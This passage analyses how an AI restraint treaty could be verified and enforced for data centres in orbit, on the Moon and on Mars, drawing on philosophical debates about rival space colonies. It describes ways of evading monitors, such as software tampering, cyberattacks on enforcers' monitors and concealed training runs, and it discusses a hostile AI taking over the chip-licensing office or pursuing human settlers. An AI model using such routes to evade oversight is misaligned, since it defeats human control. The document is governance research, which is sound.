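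Space diplomats have not filled the gap either. Azcárate Ortega, a space lawyer, reports that states have held little dedicated discussion of AI in space, though she expects the subject to come up in the UN working group on preventing an arms race in space. The UN's space office has recommended an "international code of practice for AI in space", according to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026). But the office's recommendations concern how much humans should oversee AI that operates spacecraft, so an orbital data centre could follow them while training a forbidden model. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, mentions accountability and compliance across jurisdictions as open problems for orbital computing.

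Drafters could close most of the gap by making each party answerable for computing on any object that it registers, launches, licenses or supplies with chips. To escape the agreement, an operator would then have to avoid the member states at all four steps.

### What an inspector could check

Launches are the easiest thing to see. The United States, Russia and China have satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's engines, and commercial companies photograph launch sites daily. A gigawatt of computing in orbit would weigh about 10,000 tonnes, according to a figure from Elon Musk that van Berkel uses. Getting it there would take about 50 flights of the next version of Starship, or some 435 of SpaceX's present Falcon 9, which carries 23 tonnes. Nobody could launch that much in secret. A single satellite with a few dozen chips would be easier to hide, since it would weigh a fraction of a tonne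 and could share a rocket with other payloads.

Chips for data centres in orbit are no harder to track than chips for those on the ground, and in one respect they are easier. Satellites in low orbit last about five years, so an operator has to keep sending replacements, and inspectors could count the chips in each one at the factory or the launch site. Tracking would become harder if SpaceX succeeds with Terafab, a chip-making project with a long-term goal of one terawatt of computing hardware a year. SpaceX would then make the chips, build the satellites, launch them and operate them, so inspectors could no longer compare one firm's sales records with another's purchases.

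The US military tracks objects in orbit down to about ten centimetres across and publishes most of their orbits, and amateurs follow many of the satellites it leaves out. SpaceX publishes precise positions for its satellites about once an hour so that others can avoid them. An inspector could learn something about a satellite's work from these data, because satellites that train a model together have to fly close to each other. The bandwidth of their laser links falls with the square of the distance, so the links are fast enough for training only over short distances. Van Berkel assumes that the satellites in his grid fly a few hundred metres apart, and Google's design puts 81 of them in a formation with a radius of about one kilometre.

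Starmind's sample layout is far looser. Neighbouring satellites are about 4 kilometres apart in its densest rings, which hold more than 11,000 satellites each, and about 134 kilometres apart in the rings with 333. Over 4 kilometres, the same lasers would carry roughly 1/180 as much data as over 300 metres. If thousands of these satellites closed up into a tight formation, tracking radars would show it, and inspectors would have good reason to suspect a training run. But a loose constellation could also train if methods that need far less communication come to work for frontier models. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such methods to train a modest language model on computers spread over three continents.

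Heat gives away how much power a satellite uses. In space, a computer can only get rid of heat by radiating it, and a surface of area A at temperature T radiates

P = A × σ × T⁴

where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. A Starmind satellite has a double-sided radiator of 110 square metres, or 220 counting both sides. At 370 kelvin (97 °C), which Musk has given as the temperature that AI chips are designed for, it would give off about 234 kilowatts, close to the satellite's peak power. An observer who measured the radiator's size and temperature could run the calculation backwards. Van Berkel expects the glow to be a major headache for infrared astronomers, so sensitive instruments should be able to pick it up.

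A satellite in sunlight gives off about as much heat as it absorbs, whether or not its chips are running, because solar panels that deliver no electricity get warmer. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the total heat whether the chips are running, and has to measure the radiator separately from the panels. This probably requires observing the satellite up close from another spacecraft. Companies such as Australia's HEO already sell photographs of other people's satellites, but measuring an AI satellite's workload by its radiator is still only a calculation, not an established inspection method.

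Radio signals will reveal less about these satellites than they did about earlier ones. SpaceX intends to send nearly all of Starmind's traffic by laser, and an eavesdropper would have to place a receiver in the narrow beam. The electronics leak faint radio noise, which the European radio telescope LOFAR has recorded from Starlink satellites, but this shows little more than that something is switched on. The traffic must still reach the ground, and a state that hosts a ground station can measure how much data passes through it, though encryption would hide the content.

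No outside sensor can detect what a chip is computing, in orbit or on the ground. On the ground, inspectors can find out by visiting, questioning engineers and attaching monitoring devices. For chips in orbit, they would have to install the devices before launch, together with a way to send back readings that the operator cannot forge.

Inspectors cannot visit a data centre in orbit, but neither can its owner, which is an advantage for enforcement. On the ground, a violator can open a rack at night and bypass the monitor. After launch, nobody can touch a satellite's hardware without sending a spacecraft to it, which other states would see. The operator could still tamper through software, so the monitor's designers would have to assume that the operator controls every program outside the monitor. If states agreed on sealed monitors, checking a data centre in orbit might be easier than checking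 one in a hostile country, but without that agreement it would be nearly impossible.

### Stopping a violator

| Means | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Order from the responsible state | Police can enter and enforce it | The operator must send the command, and nobody can enter |
| Cutting power | The grid company can disconnect the site | Each satellite has its own solar panels |
| Cutting communications | Engineers can cut the cables | States can refuse ground stations, but traffic can come down in another country |
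| Withholding supplies | The site may run for years on spare parts | Satellites wear out in about five years |
| Force | One or a few fixed targets | Thousands of moving targets, and debris |

If the responsible state cooperates, stopping a violator in orbit is simple. SpaceX's engineers and control rooms are in the United States, and a court order to them would work as well as an order to a data centre in Memphis. It is harder if the state protects the violator. Other governments can refuse frequencies and ground stations, as Libnanews points out, but they cannot forbid a satellite to fly over them. A launch ban works, but slowly. If an operator replaces its satellites evenly over five years, a ban removes a fifth of the constellation each year. That would eventually wear down a constellation built to run forbidden models, but far too late if breakout takes weeks.

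Destroying the satellites with missiles would be a bad option even for a state able to do it. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, it left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, many of which are still in orbit. Stopping a gigawatt of computing in orbit would mean hitting at least 4,000 targets, compared with a single site on the ground, and the debris would threaten the attacker's own satellites too. Cyberattacks create no debris. Azcárate Ortega warns that they are relatively easy to mount and hard to trace, and that their effects range from temporary disruption to the destruction of a whole system. They could help a government stop a violator without starting a war, but they could also help a violator disable the enforcers' monitors.

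The regime could avoid most of this by requiring satellites to carry a shutdown mechanism before launch. Researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new coded licence. Near Earth, each licence could be very short. A satellite that can talk only to a single ground station might be out of contact for most of each orbit (*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) considers a case where the gap is 86 minutes), so its licence would have to last an hour and a half. Starmind, with its laser links to the Starlink network, could request a new one every minute. Inspectors who became suspicious could shut a satellite down by refusing to renew its licence. But all the states involved would have to trust whoever issues the licences, since the issuer could also shut down an honest competitor or a country's hospitals. No company has yet built such a system into its satellites,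 and the chips already in orbit will never have it.

### The Moon

The Moon is the only place near Earth where inspectors would have a treaty right to enter a data centre, under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty. No state has ever used that article to visit another's installation, and nobody has stood on the Moon since December 1972. There is also hardly anything to inspect so far. Lonestar, a Florida company, sent a small data-storage unit there in 2025 and tested it on the way, but the lander carrying it fell on its side and soon ran out of power.

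The right would also be weaker than it looks. Visitors to a Moon base must give advance notice so that the host can prepare, which gives a violator days or weeks to delete a program. By contrast, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets inspectors enter any station at any time, and states have used this power for decades. Access on the Moon also depends on reciprocity, so a state that keeps its own base closed can hardly demand entry to another's. The article lets visitors look around but does not entitle them to read a computer's memory or attach a monitor, though an AI agreement could add these powers for its own members. The journey takes about three days, and preparing a crew and a lander takes far longer unless the regime keeps them ready.

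In most other respects, a computer on the Moon would be easier to supervise than one in orbit. It stays in one place, and as long as all its parts come from Earth, they have to pass through the same launch sites. SpaceX plans to build a mass driver, a track on the lunar surface that would launch payloads into space by electromagnetic force, without rockets. The project is still conjecture. If it succeeded, and if factories on the Moon could build satellites, those satellites would never pass an inspector at a launch site on Earth, although their processors would until somebody built a chip factory on the Moon.

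## Supervising AI on Mars and in the outer solar system

Nobody has been to Mars, and the only computers there are small ones on robotic spacecraft, so a Martian AI industry is conjecture, but the distances are known. A message to Mars and its reply take between 6 and 44 minutes in total, so a government on Earth could learn of a breach, debate it and send orders the same day. Sending somebody to carry out those orders would take anywhere from months to almost three years.

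### Why force arrives late

Earth and Mars orbit the Sun at different speeds, and NASA explains that they line up for the most energy-efficient trip about once every 26 months. A spacecraft that leaves then can follow a Hohmann transfer, an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and Mars's at the other. The flight takes seven to nine months, according to Astronomy (2018), and launching at other times can make it much longer. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, assumes six months in a post quoted in PJ Media's *Musk Shifts Gears* (2026).

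If armed ships were waiting in Earth orbit with full tanks, they would reach Mars six to nine months after a breach that began just before a launch window. If the breach began just after the window closed, they would have to wait 26 months for the next one and would arrive after 32 to 35 months. The average for a breach at a random moment would be about 20 months, but anyone can calculate the windows decades ahead and time a breach accordingly, so a designer should plan for 35 months.

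Because launch windows to Mars are short, even a brief hesitation can delay a response by years. The windows last a few weeks at most, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A government that hears of a breach a week before a window closes, and deliberates for a month, must wait more than two years for the next one.

Launching early doesn't help much. NASA launched its ESCAPADE probes in November 2025, a year before the next window, planning for them to wait in space. *Live long and loiter* gives their arrival date as September 2027, 22 months after launch. Warships could also wait in space to be ready on the first day of a window, but they could not leave for Mars until it opened. Stronger engines could widen the windows and shorten the flight. Mariner 7 flew past Mars in 1969 after about 130 days, without slowing down to stop there. A weapon would not have to slow down either, but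 an inspector would.

Farther out, the windows come more often, because the outer planets move so slowly that Earth overtakes each of them about once a year. The flights are much longer, however. These figures are calculated for the Hohmann transfer:

| Destination | Time between windows | Flight | Longest wait plus flight | One-way light delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 26 months | 8.5 months | 2.9 years | 3 to 22 minutes |
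| Jupiter | 13 months | 2.7 years | 3.8 years | 33 to 54 minutes |
| Saturn | 12 months | 6 years | 7 years | 1.1 to 1.5 hours |
| Neptune | 12 months | 31 years | 32 years | about 4 hours |

A spacecraft can shorten the trip by swinging past other planets on the way. Voyager 2 reached Neptune in 12 years, but it was going far too fast to stop there.

The regime could avoid the wait by keeping a force permanently in orbit around Mars. The Outer Space Treaty forbids military bases on celestial bodies but not stations in orbit around them. The crew could reach a settlement within hours and, unlike a patrol at Proxima Centauri, could ask Earth for permission to act and have the answer in under an hour. This would make Mars about as easy to police as the Moon, but it would require a relief crew at every launch window, which is a lot to pay for supervising a settlement of a few dozen people.

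### Levers that work without a ship

As long as a settlement depends on deliveries, enforcers have easier options. The most useful is to limit how many advanced chips leave Earth, because Mars must import all of them until it has its own chip industry.

Nobody could control the AI models themselves this way, because they can be sent as data. In April 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data by laser at 25 megabits per second from 226 million kilometres away, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, a one-terabyte file, big enough to hold a large language model, would reach Mars in less than four days. So the regime has to count hardware, because a settlement with too few chips can't run a forbidden model even if someone sends it one.

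Cutting off supplies after a breach works much more slowly. To survive the failure of one cargo ship, a settlement needs stores for well over 26 months, so an embargo might take two or three years to hurt, and an armed ship could arrive by then. The most harmful shortages would also kill people. A threat to let thousands of settlers suffocate because a few engineers broke an AI agreement is hard to believe, and carrying it out would be monstrous.

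If each chip on Mars needed a new licence code daily, withholding the code would stop the chip within a day. Similar expiring licences have been proposed for chips in orbit. A light delay of 22 minutes would not affect this. But the Sun comes between Earth and Mars for about two weeks in every 26 months, and NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft during that time. The licences would have to last through that gap, or a relay satellite would have to pass the codes around the Sun. The computers that run the air supply should not need a licence.

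Companies already use a weaker version of this method. Starlink's 2026 terms for aircraft let the company revoke a customer's software licence. They also let it suspend service without notice if a government agency asks. Starlink can do both remotely. But cutting a connection would not stop a chip that already holds a forbidden model, so the licence has to be built into the chip. Unlike a satellite's owner, settlers would have years alone with that chip and could try to defeat the mechanism.

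For this reason inspectors have to live on site, where they could check seals, read monitors and talk to engineers without waiting for a launch window. But they would depend on the people they were inspecting for air, and could go home only when a window opened. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors expelled from a Mars settlement might have nowhere to go, and in a crisis they would be hostages. They would need their own air, power and radio, and sealed instruments that kept transmitting even if somebody locked the inspectors out.

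The licences would work almost as well in the outer solar system, since a four-hour delay matters little when each code lasts a day. Resident inspectors would be posted there for many years, and those near Neptune for life.

### What would end the dependence

In a talk to the Mars Society's 2020 convention, reported by IBTimes UK, Musk proposed judging a Mars colony by whether it could survive if supplies from Earth stopped. Estimates of how many people that would take differ enormously. Jean-Marc Salotti, a French engineer, calculated in 2020 that 110 settlers could be enough. His model compares the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers have, and it assumes that Mars offers suitable resources and that the settlers have the means of production. SpaceX plans for far more people. Its board has made a permanent colony of at least a million people one condition of Musk's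 full share award, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026).

Estimates of the timeline are no firmer. Musk said in February 2026 that a city on Mars would take "20+ years" and that SpaceX would begin work on it in five to seven years. AFP's *SpaceX shifts focus from Mars to Moon, Musk says* (2026) reports that in 2016 he expected passengers to leave for Mars as soon as 2024. SpaceX let the 2026 launch window pass, and Pombo's *SpaceX posterga el viaje al Planeta Rojo para priorizar la Luna* puts the next one in late 2028 or early 2029.

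SpaceX's statements to investors are more cautious. The company hopes to send uncrewed cargo as early as 2028 but gives no timeline for the colony (Fortune, 2026). It also warns that industry on other planets relies on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable (Jalopnik, *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*). Its Starship rocket has reached orbit but must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon and Mars (Jones, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*). Most experts think settlement is at least decades away, according to Dawn's *SpaceX to give out bonus when 1m humans settle on Mars*.

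Musk's test of self-sufficiency is the wrong one for AI restraint, because a colony could learn to feed itself, make its own air and repair its pumps long before it could make AI chips. In 2021 an American hobbyist, Sam Zeloof, made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage. Chips like that could control valves. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, and making it takes machines with over 100,000 parts each, from suppliers in many countries. So there might be a long period when an embargo no longer threatened the settlers' lives but still limited their supply of AI chips. The regime would lose its best means of enforcement only when Mars built an advanced chip factory, which is another reason for an agreement to ban large chip factories.

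Energy would be easier to obtain, but hard to hide on a large scale. Mars gets about 43 per cent as much sunlight as Earth. If panels convert a fifth of it and receive a quarter of full sunlight on average, a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 34 square kilometres of them. Spacecraft in Mars orbit already photograph objects smaller than a metre. A nuclear reactor would take up far less ground, but an orbiter could look for its heat. Neither photographs nor heat detection would find 16 H100s, whose 20 kilowatts would be indistinguishable from the ordinary power use of a small village.

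Britain tried something like a factory ban in North America with the Iron Act of 1750, which prohibited new steel furnaces and certain kinds of mill in the colonies. Colonists widely ignored it. *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024* (Miller, 2024) summarises a talk by James Bennett, who notes that the northern colonies soon developed manufacturing and that by the American Revolution North American yards had built 40 per cent of the ships in the British merchant fleet. An advanced chip factory is far harder to build than a furnace and easier to spot. But the British ban failed even with officials living in the colonies, mainly because hardly anyone there wanted it to succeed.

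### How much AI-run industry could speed this up

At the same workshop, Jonas Vollmer argued that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrived by 2028 and superintelligence by 2030, large-scale expansion into space could happen within decades instead of centuries. He also warned that early settlements would be hard to change once established. His dates are assumptions, and an effective agreement would prevent the superintelligence in his scenario. Mars would then have to industrialise with whatever AI the agreement allowed.

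That might still be fast. Musk has often said that a self-sustaining city needs about a million tonnes of cargo. Suppose robots land with 100 tonnes of equipment and use it to make more equipment from Martian rock. The stock has to double about 13 times to reach a million tonnes, which takes 13 years if it doubles every year and 66 if it doubles every five years. Both rates are guesses, because nobody has built a factory that can copy itself. At the faster rate, a treaty could be renegotiated within the dependent phase, while at the slower rate that phase would outlast most of the people who signed the treaty.

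Robots also need chips, so if Mars can make every part of a robot except its processor, the supply of chips from Earth restricts how fast the robots can multiply. The regime could use this to slow industrialisation, but it would also have to count the robots' processors towards the settlement's limit, because settlers could remove them and use them to run something else. Tesla's Optimus robots may be among the first cargo that SpaceX sends to Mars, according to Fortune, so this question could come up before any person lands.

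### The "free planet"

Some people would like Mars to be independent from the start. Starlink's terms of service have called Mars a "free planet" since 2020, and the clause was still in its terms for aircraft in March 2026. Customers agree that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities" and that disputes will be settled through "self-governing principles" that the settlers will establish. SpaceX has kept this clause while changing which law applies on Earth and the Moon. The 2020 terms applied Californian law, according to Space Australia's *Starlink User Agreement Requires You To Recognise Mars As A "Free Planet"*. Starlink terms from September 2025 apply Texas law, and the aircraft terms apply the law of the country where the customer uses the service.

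The space lawyer Antonino Salmeri argues in *No, Mars is not a free planet, no matter what SpaceX says* (2020) that the clause has no legal force under the Outer Space Treaty. Phaup, writing for a University of Richmond law journal, also considers it void. A contract between a company and its customers cannot release the United States from its duty to supervise that company in space. The clause is partly right, because the treaty rules out territorial claims on Mars but not jurisdiction over ships and crews. It also covers only disputes about an internet service that is not in use on Mars. The clause matters because it shows what the most likely founder of a settlement wants, and that founder would also own the ships needed to control supplies.

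In a 2016 paper and his book *Sovereign Mars* (2022), Jacob Haqq-Misra argues for an autonomous Mars, drawing on legal questions similar to those in his work on interstellar sovereignty. He hopes that a society left to itself would develop new values and ideas that people on Earth could learn from. Under his proposal, settlers would give up their citizenship on Earth, Earth's governments and companies could not interfere or trade with Mars, and equipment brought from Earth would stay on Mars permanently.

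These terms would remove almost all of Earth's leverage over the settlement. Earth could not withhold supplies if it did not trade with the settlement, and inspectors or licences would count as interference. States that found his case attractive would have to write an exception for AI into the settlement's founding terms, and the settlers would have to accept it as a rule of their own. The settlers might well accept it if they feared superintelligence as much as people on Earth did.

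### Mars as a refuge

SpaceX told investors that settling other worlds would ensure "species-level redundancy", according to Newswav's *Elon Musk’s wants to send a million people to Mars*. The idea is sound for an asteroid impact, a pandemic or a nuclear war, provided that the settlement can live without Earth, but a hostile AI could follow people there. Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Musk once described Mars to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as a place to escape to if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow.

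Going farther away would not necessarily help, even with a head start of centuries. If settlers leave H years before their pursuer and travel at speed v₁, and the pursuer travels at v₂, it catches up after

t = H × v₁ / (v₂ − v₁)

Settlers who left 500 years earlier at 1 per cent of the speed of light would be five light-years away, and a pursuer at 10 per cent would catch them in about 56 years. An AI would probably be faster than human settlers because its ships need no air, food or living space and can accelerate harder than a human body can bear. It could also build more ships at each stop without waiting for children to grow up. But the catch-up time depends on the difference in speed, so settlers who used equally fast uncrewed ships and raised people at the destination could keep their lead. Even an AI that caught the settlers would not necessarily conquer them.

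Mars could therefore be a refuge only from a dangerous AI that did not seek to leave Earth or that destroyed itself along with its makers. But somebody might also build the dangerous AI on Mars. A settlement of a few thousand people with imported chips would add very little to this risk, which arguably depends on how many people work on AI and not on how many planets they live on. The risk would grow a good deal more if Mars had a million people with their own chip factories and no inspectors.

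A Mars colony can serve as a refuge only if it can survive without supplies from Earth, but that independence would remove most of Earth's means of enforcing AI restraint there. The licensing system could also endanger the colony, because a hostile AI that took over Earth would control the office that issues the codes and could switch off every advanced chip on Mars without sending a ship.

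## Whether independent colonies would become rivals

If self-sufficient colonies stayed friendly and shared Earth's view of AI, there would be little need to enforce AI restraint. Some scholars instead expect them to grow apart and go to war. All such forecasts are conjecture because no colony exists, but some steps in the reasoning have much better support than others.

### Torres's argument

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, made the best-known case for pessimism in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) and summarised it in the magazine Nautilus. Nick Bostrom had argued that every delay in settling space wastes an enormous number of possible good lives. Torres doubts that the lives would be good, for five reasons:

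1. Settlers in different places become different. Natural selection would eventually produce new species, and technology that alters bodies and brains would do so faster. Languages, religions and governments would diverge too.
2. Different peoples distrust each other. They would struggle to read each other's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious and could suffer.
3. No common ruler could keep the peace over such distances.
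4. Deterrence would fail as well. With perhaps billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked, and a threat to retaliate against an unknown attacker frightens nobody.
5. Future weapons, such as redirected asteroids, would make the resulting wars catastrophic.

The claim about a common ruler comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Hobbes thought that people without a government fight because they compete for scarce goods, fear for their safety, and want a reputation that scares others off. His remedy was a ruler with a monopoly on force, which he called the Leviathan. Torres thinks a cosmic Leviathan is impossible because its police would come too late, the same response-time problem that arises in enforcing restraint on AI. A signal to Gliese 581, a star about 20 light-years away, takes 20 years, and a ship at a quarter of the speed of light would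 take about 80.

The legal scholar John Danaher examines Torres's argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). Torres anticipates the objection that peace sometimes holds on Earth without a world government, which some scholars credit to democracy or trade, and answers that nobody can guarantee that colonies will be democratic or trade with each other. Danaher notes that the premises show only that people who settle space cannot rule out a catastrophic war. Torres goes much further and treats every second of delay in settling space as "immensely desirable". This advice relies on the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Danaher objects that the rule would forbid many ordinary activities, and that people who reason this way are the most likely to attack a neighbour as a precaution.

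### How fear alone can start a war

In a Hobbesian trap, two sides that both prefer peace attack each other out of fear. Suppose colonies A and B must each decide whether to strike or wait, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives A's losses in arbitrary units, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | 100 |
| **A strikes** | 20 | 60 |

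Peace is the best outcome for both. But if A thinks B will strike with probability p, A expects to lose 100p by waiting and 20(1 − p) + 60p by striking. A therefore expects to lose less by striking whenever p is more than one third.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of colonies are aggressive and always strike. Another 25 per cent are nervous, and strike if they see more than a 5 per cent chance of attack. The other 65 per cent are ordinary colonies, with the losses in the table. The aggressive colonies create a 10 per cent chance of attack, so the nervous ones strike. An ordinary colony then faces a 35 per cent chance of attack and strikes too, so all the colonies go to war, although 90 per cent of them wanted peace. If only 20 per cent were nervous, the chance of attack would be 30 per cent and the ordinary colonies would wait.

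Distance makes fear harder to calm, because a colony at Proxima Centauri that asks Earth about its intentions waits eight and a half years for an answer. But the trap also arises only if striking first helps the striker. If striking first reduced A's loss in a war only from 100 to 95, A would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of an attack before striking became the better choice. Whether an attack across light-years could do enough damage depends on physics and military cost. Danaher suspects that isolation would make the trap less likely, since colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight about. He asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

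### Ćirković's reply

The most detailed answer to Torres is *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019). Ćirković first argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, and that beings that design themselves would leave these traits behind. Minds running on computers, for example, could copy themselves easily and would have no genes to pass on. He thinks anyone who expects war among such beings has to explain what would make them aggressive.

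This weakens two of Hobbes's motives, competition and reputation, but does much less against fear. The ordinary colonies in the example are not aggressive. Any being that wants to go on existing, for whatever reason, can have losses like those in the table.

Ćirković's point about distance is stronger. He accuses Torres of treating all settlement alike. He says that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more would have the consequences that Torres describes.

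*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can extend about as far as a message travels in three months and an army in six. Radio reaches every planet in the solar system within hours, but takes 17 times the three-month limit to reach Proxima Centauri. The army limit is harder to meet even within the solar system, since a force sent from Earth to Mars could need up to 35 months if it had to wait for a launch window. Four empires are a small sample, and nobody has tested the rule on societies with radio, but no plausible adjustment would bring another star within it.

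Ćirković calculates that tearing apart the stars of the Milky Way would require about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. This would take tens of millions of years, giving the enemy time to prepare. He therefore has good reason to dismiss Torres's talk of weapons that destroy galaxies, but a weapon that can destroy a colony would be enough to create the trap. He also argues that plunder would be pointless while billions of stars stood undefended, and that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. If he is right about defence, the prediction of catastrophic war mostly fails.

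Ćirković then applies Torres's reasoning to Earth. Genetic engineering and cultural change will make people on Earth more diverse too, so if diversity leads to war, governments ought to suppress it here. Ćirković finds that conclusion repugnant and adds that humanity's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. But this comparison ignores distance. On Earth, a police force or an international body can reach different peoples before they destroy each other, and Torres's argument depends on nobody being able to do this between the stars.

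Ćirković's last argument about conflict concerns the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Torres inferred from it that space would fill with beings of every kind. Ćirković replies that some goals would win. For example, a machine that wanted only spaceships would defeat one that wanted only paperclips, and would leave more descendants. This is a reason to expect fewer kinds of society than Torres does, but not to expect peaceful ones, because the goals that spread would be those that help their owners expand. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Ćirković's claim that natural selection would stop mattering.

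Ćirković's argument mainly weakens the prediction of war. He says little about the claim that no government could rule several stars, and he calls it "rather indisputable" that settlement leads to diversity.

### Deudney's case for staying home

Torres drew on a book that was then unpublished, *Dark Skies* (2020) by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Deudney argues that people should give up plans to colonise Mars and the asteroids for at least several centuries, though not for ever. He lists six dangers of settlement:

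- wars between worlds;
- the use of asteroids as weapons;
- the loss of existing restraints on dangerous technology;
- a world government on Earth that turns totalitarian under threat from space;
- the emergence of new species hostile to humans;
- disasters that nobody can foresee.

Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* explains how the first of these would come about: different environments in space would breed different cultures.

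Of the dangers Deudney describes, the loss of restraints, which he calls "restraint reversal", is the most directly relevant to AI. Military rivalry between Earth and its settlements would make governments less willing to limit nuclear weapons, nanotechnology or superintelligence. He rates this danger as serious, but below war and hostile new species. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of AI restraint believe, that rating is too low.

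*Not so dark skies*, a rebuttal in The Space Review by an advocate of settlement, argues that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them, in which a single nuclear war or pandemic might kill everyone. It also argues that he quantifies nothing, and that his theory of geopolitics is based on a planet whose borders do not move, while the distance between Mars and Earth changes sevenfold. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), another hostile review, finds little support for the claim that Deudney's own policies would produce better results.

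The demand for a comparison is fair, but other parts of the rebuttal are less convincing. One is the argument that settlers will avoid provocations because a space habitat is so fragile. In the example of the two colonies, a fragile colony loses more by waiting for an attack and so has more reason to strike first. Another is the reply about restraint, that nobody can know centuries ahead how treaties will fare. This is true, but it is an equally good reason not to count on treaties surviving.

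Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, opens his reply to Deudney with Immanuel Kant's hope for a union that would grow to include all the peoples of the Earth. A federation of planets within the solar system is at least physically possible, since a radio message reaches Neptune in four hours, while letters between the thirteen American states took days or weeks in 1787. Between stars, a federal court would need years to hear from both sides.

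### Gottlieb's way of weighing the risks

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb tries to make the moral choice explicit with two numbers taken from the researcher David Althaus. The n-rate is how many units of good a person would demand in return for accepting one unit of bad. The e-ratio is how many units of good the person expects the future to contain for each unit of bad. People can find their n-rate by imagining a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and asking how many happy people it would take to make that world worth creating.

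Someone with an n-rate of 10 and an e-ratio of 3 should put preventing suffering ahead of making sure humanity survives. If they think settlement would make vast suffering more likely, they should oppose it even if it protects people from extinction. Someone with an n-rate of 2 and the same e-ratio should put survival first, and probably support settlement. Two people can therefore accept every factual claim in the dispute between Torres and Ćirković and still disagree about what to do. Wars between colonies would lower the e-ratio, but the framework can't be used to work out by how much. Gottlieb hesitantly supports settlement, partly because a catastrophe on one world would often spare the others.

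### Would colonies diverge?

Values can change fast even without distance. Gallup polls found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent in 2021. Those 63 years are not much longer than the 47 that Earth might need to respond to a breach at Proxima Centauri. This is an example of value drift, because a society's aims changed a great deal without anyone deciding that they should. Such changes are equally hard to predict whether or not they are for the better.

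Separation adds to cultural drift. Latin became several languages after the western Roman Empire fell. The Moriori shared their origins with the Māori of New Zealand, but came to forbid killing in war after their ancestors settled the Chatham Islands, 800 kilometres away, around 1500. Settlers may also differ from the people they leave behind from the start, since volunteers for a one-way voyage are unlikely to be a random sample.

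Biological change is far slower. Aboriginal Australians lived largely apart from other populations for some 50,000 years and remained the same species as everyone else. Torres's new species would have to come from technology, and nobody can estimate how fast that would happen.

There are three main reasons to expect convergence instead. First, if moral truths exist, and intelligent beings tend to discover them and act on them, distant societies might reach the same values independently. Brian Tomasik doubts this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. Moral truth may not exist, and even if it does, a superintelligence could know it without caring, much as many brilliant people know that farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

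Shared AI systems are a more concrete reason. If colonists took copies of the same permitted models and relied on their advice, those models might keep the colonies' opinions similar, as a common scripture or legal code once did. But the colonies would also share the models' mistakes, and several might misjudge the same dangerous design in the same way.

Similar incentives could also produce similar societies. Every colony needs energy, repairs and some means of settling disputes, and news from Earth would keep arriving by radio. But the same incentives work against AI restraint, because every colony would find a powerful AI useful. Agreement between colonies helps only if it includes keeping the limits on AI.

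### Would divergent colonies fight?

The evidence that independent colonies would go to war is much weaker than the evidence that they would diverge. Britain and the United States have grown apart in many ways since 1776 and last fought each other in 1815. The European powers that went to war in 1914 had similar institutions, and the British king was a cousin of the German emperor. Statistical studies of wars since 1816 have found that neighbouring states fight far more often than distant ones, which supports Danaher's view of isolation.

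The history of the Moriori is the best evidence both for and against rivalry between colonies. For about three centuries the sea kept them and the Māori apart, and their different values caused no war. In 1835 some 900 Māori with guns arrived on a European ship, killed around 300 of the 1,700 or so Moriori and enslaved the rest. The Moriori ban on killing did not protect them once better transport let the Māori reach them. Colonies might likewise live peacefully only while attack remained impractical.

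### Breaking the agreement without hostility

AI restraint can fail even if Torres is wrong about war. Suppose a colony will build a forbidden AI if the expected loss is smaller than the benefit, that is, if

p × L < B

where p is the chance of catastrophe, L the loss and B the benefit. If the loss is 50 times the benefit, the colony builds the AI whenever it puts p below 2 per cent. Earth, which estimates 10 per cent, keeps to the ban. A colony that estimates 1 per cent does not, although it has the same values as Earth and wishes it well. The benefit can differ too. A settlement short of doctors and engineers might gain twice as much from the AI, and would then accept a risk of up to 4 per cent.

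Gottlieb gives two reasons to doubt that settlement would weaken restraint on superintelligence. Colonists would know that distance does not protect them from it, and people will probably develop superintelligence before or during settlement anyway, so there would be little left to restrain. The second reason assumes that restraint has already failed, so it does not show that a working regime would survive settlement.

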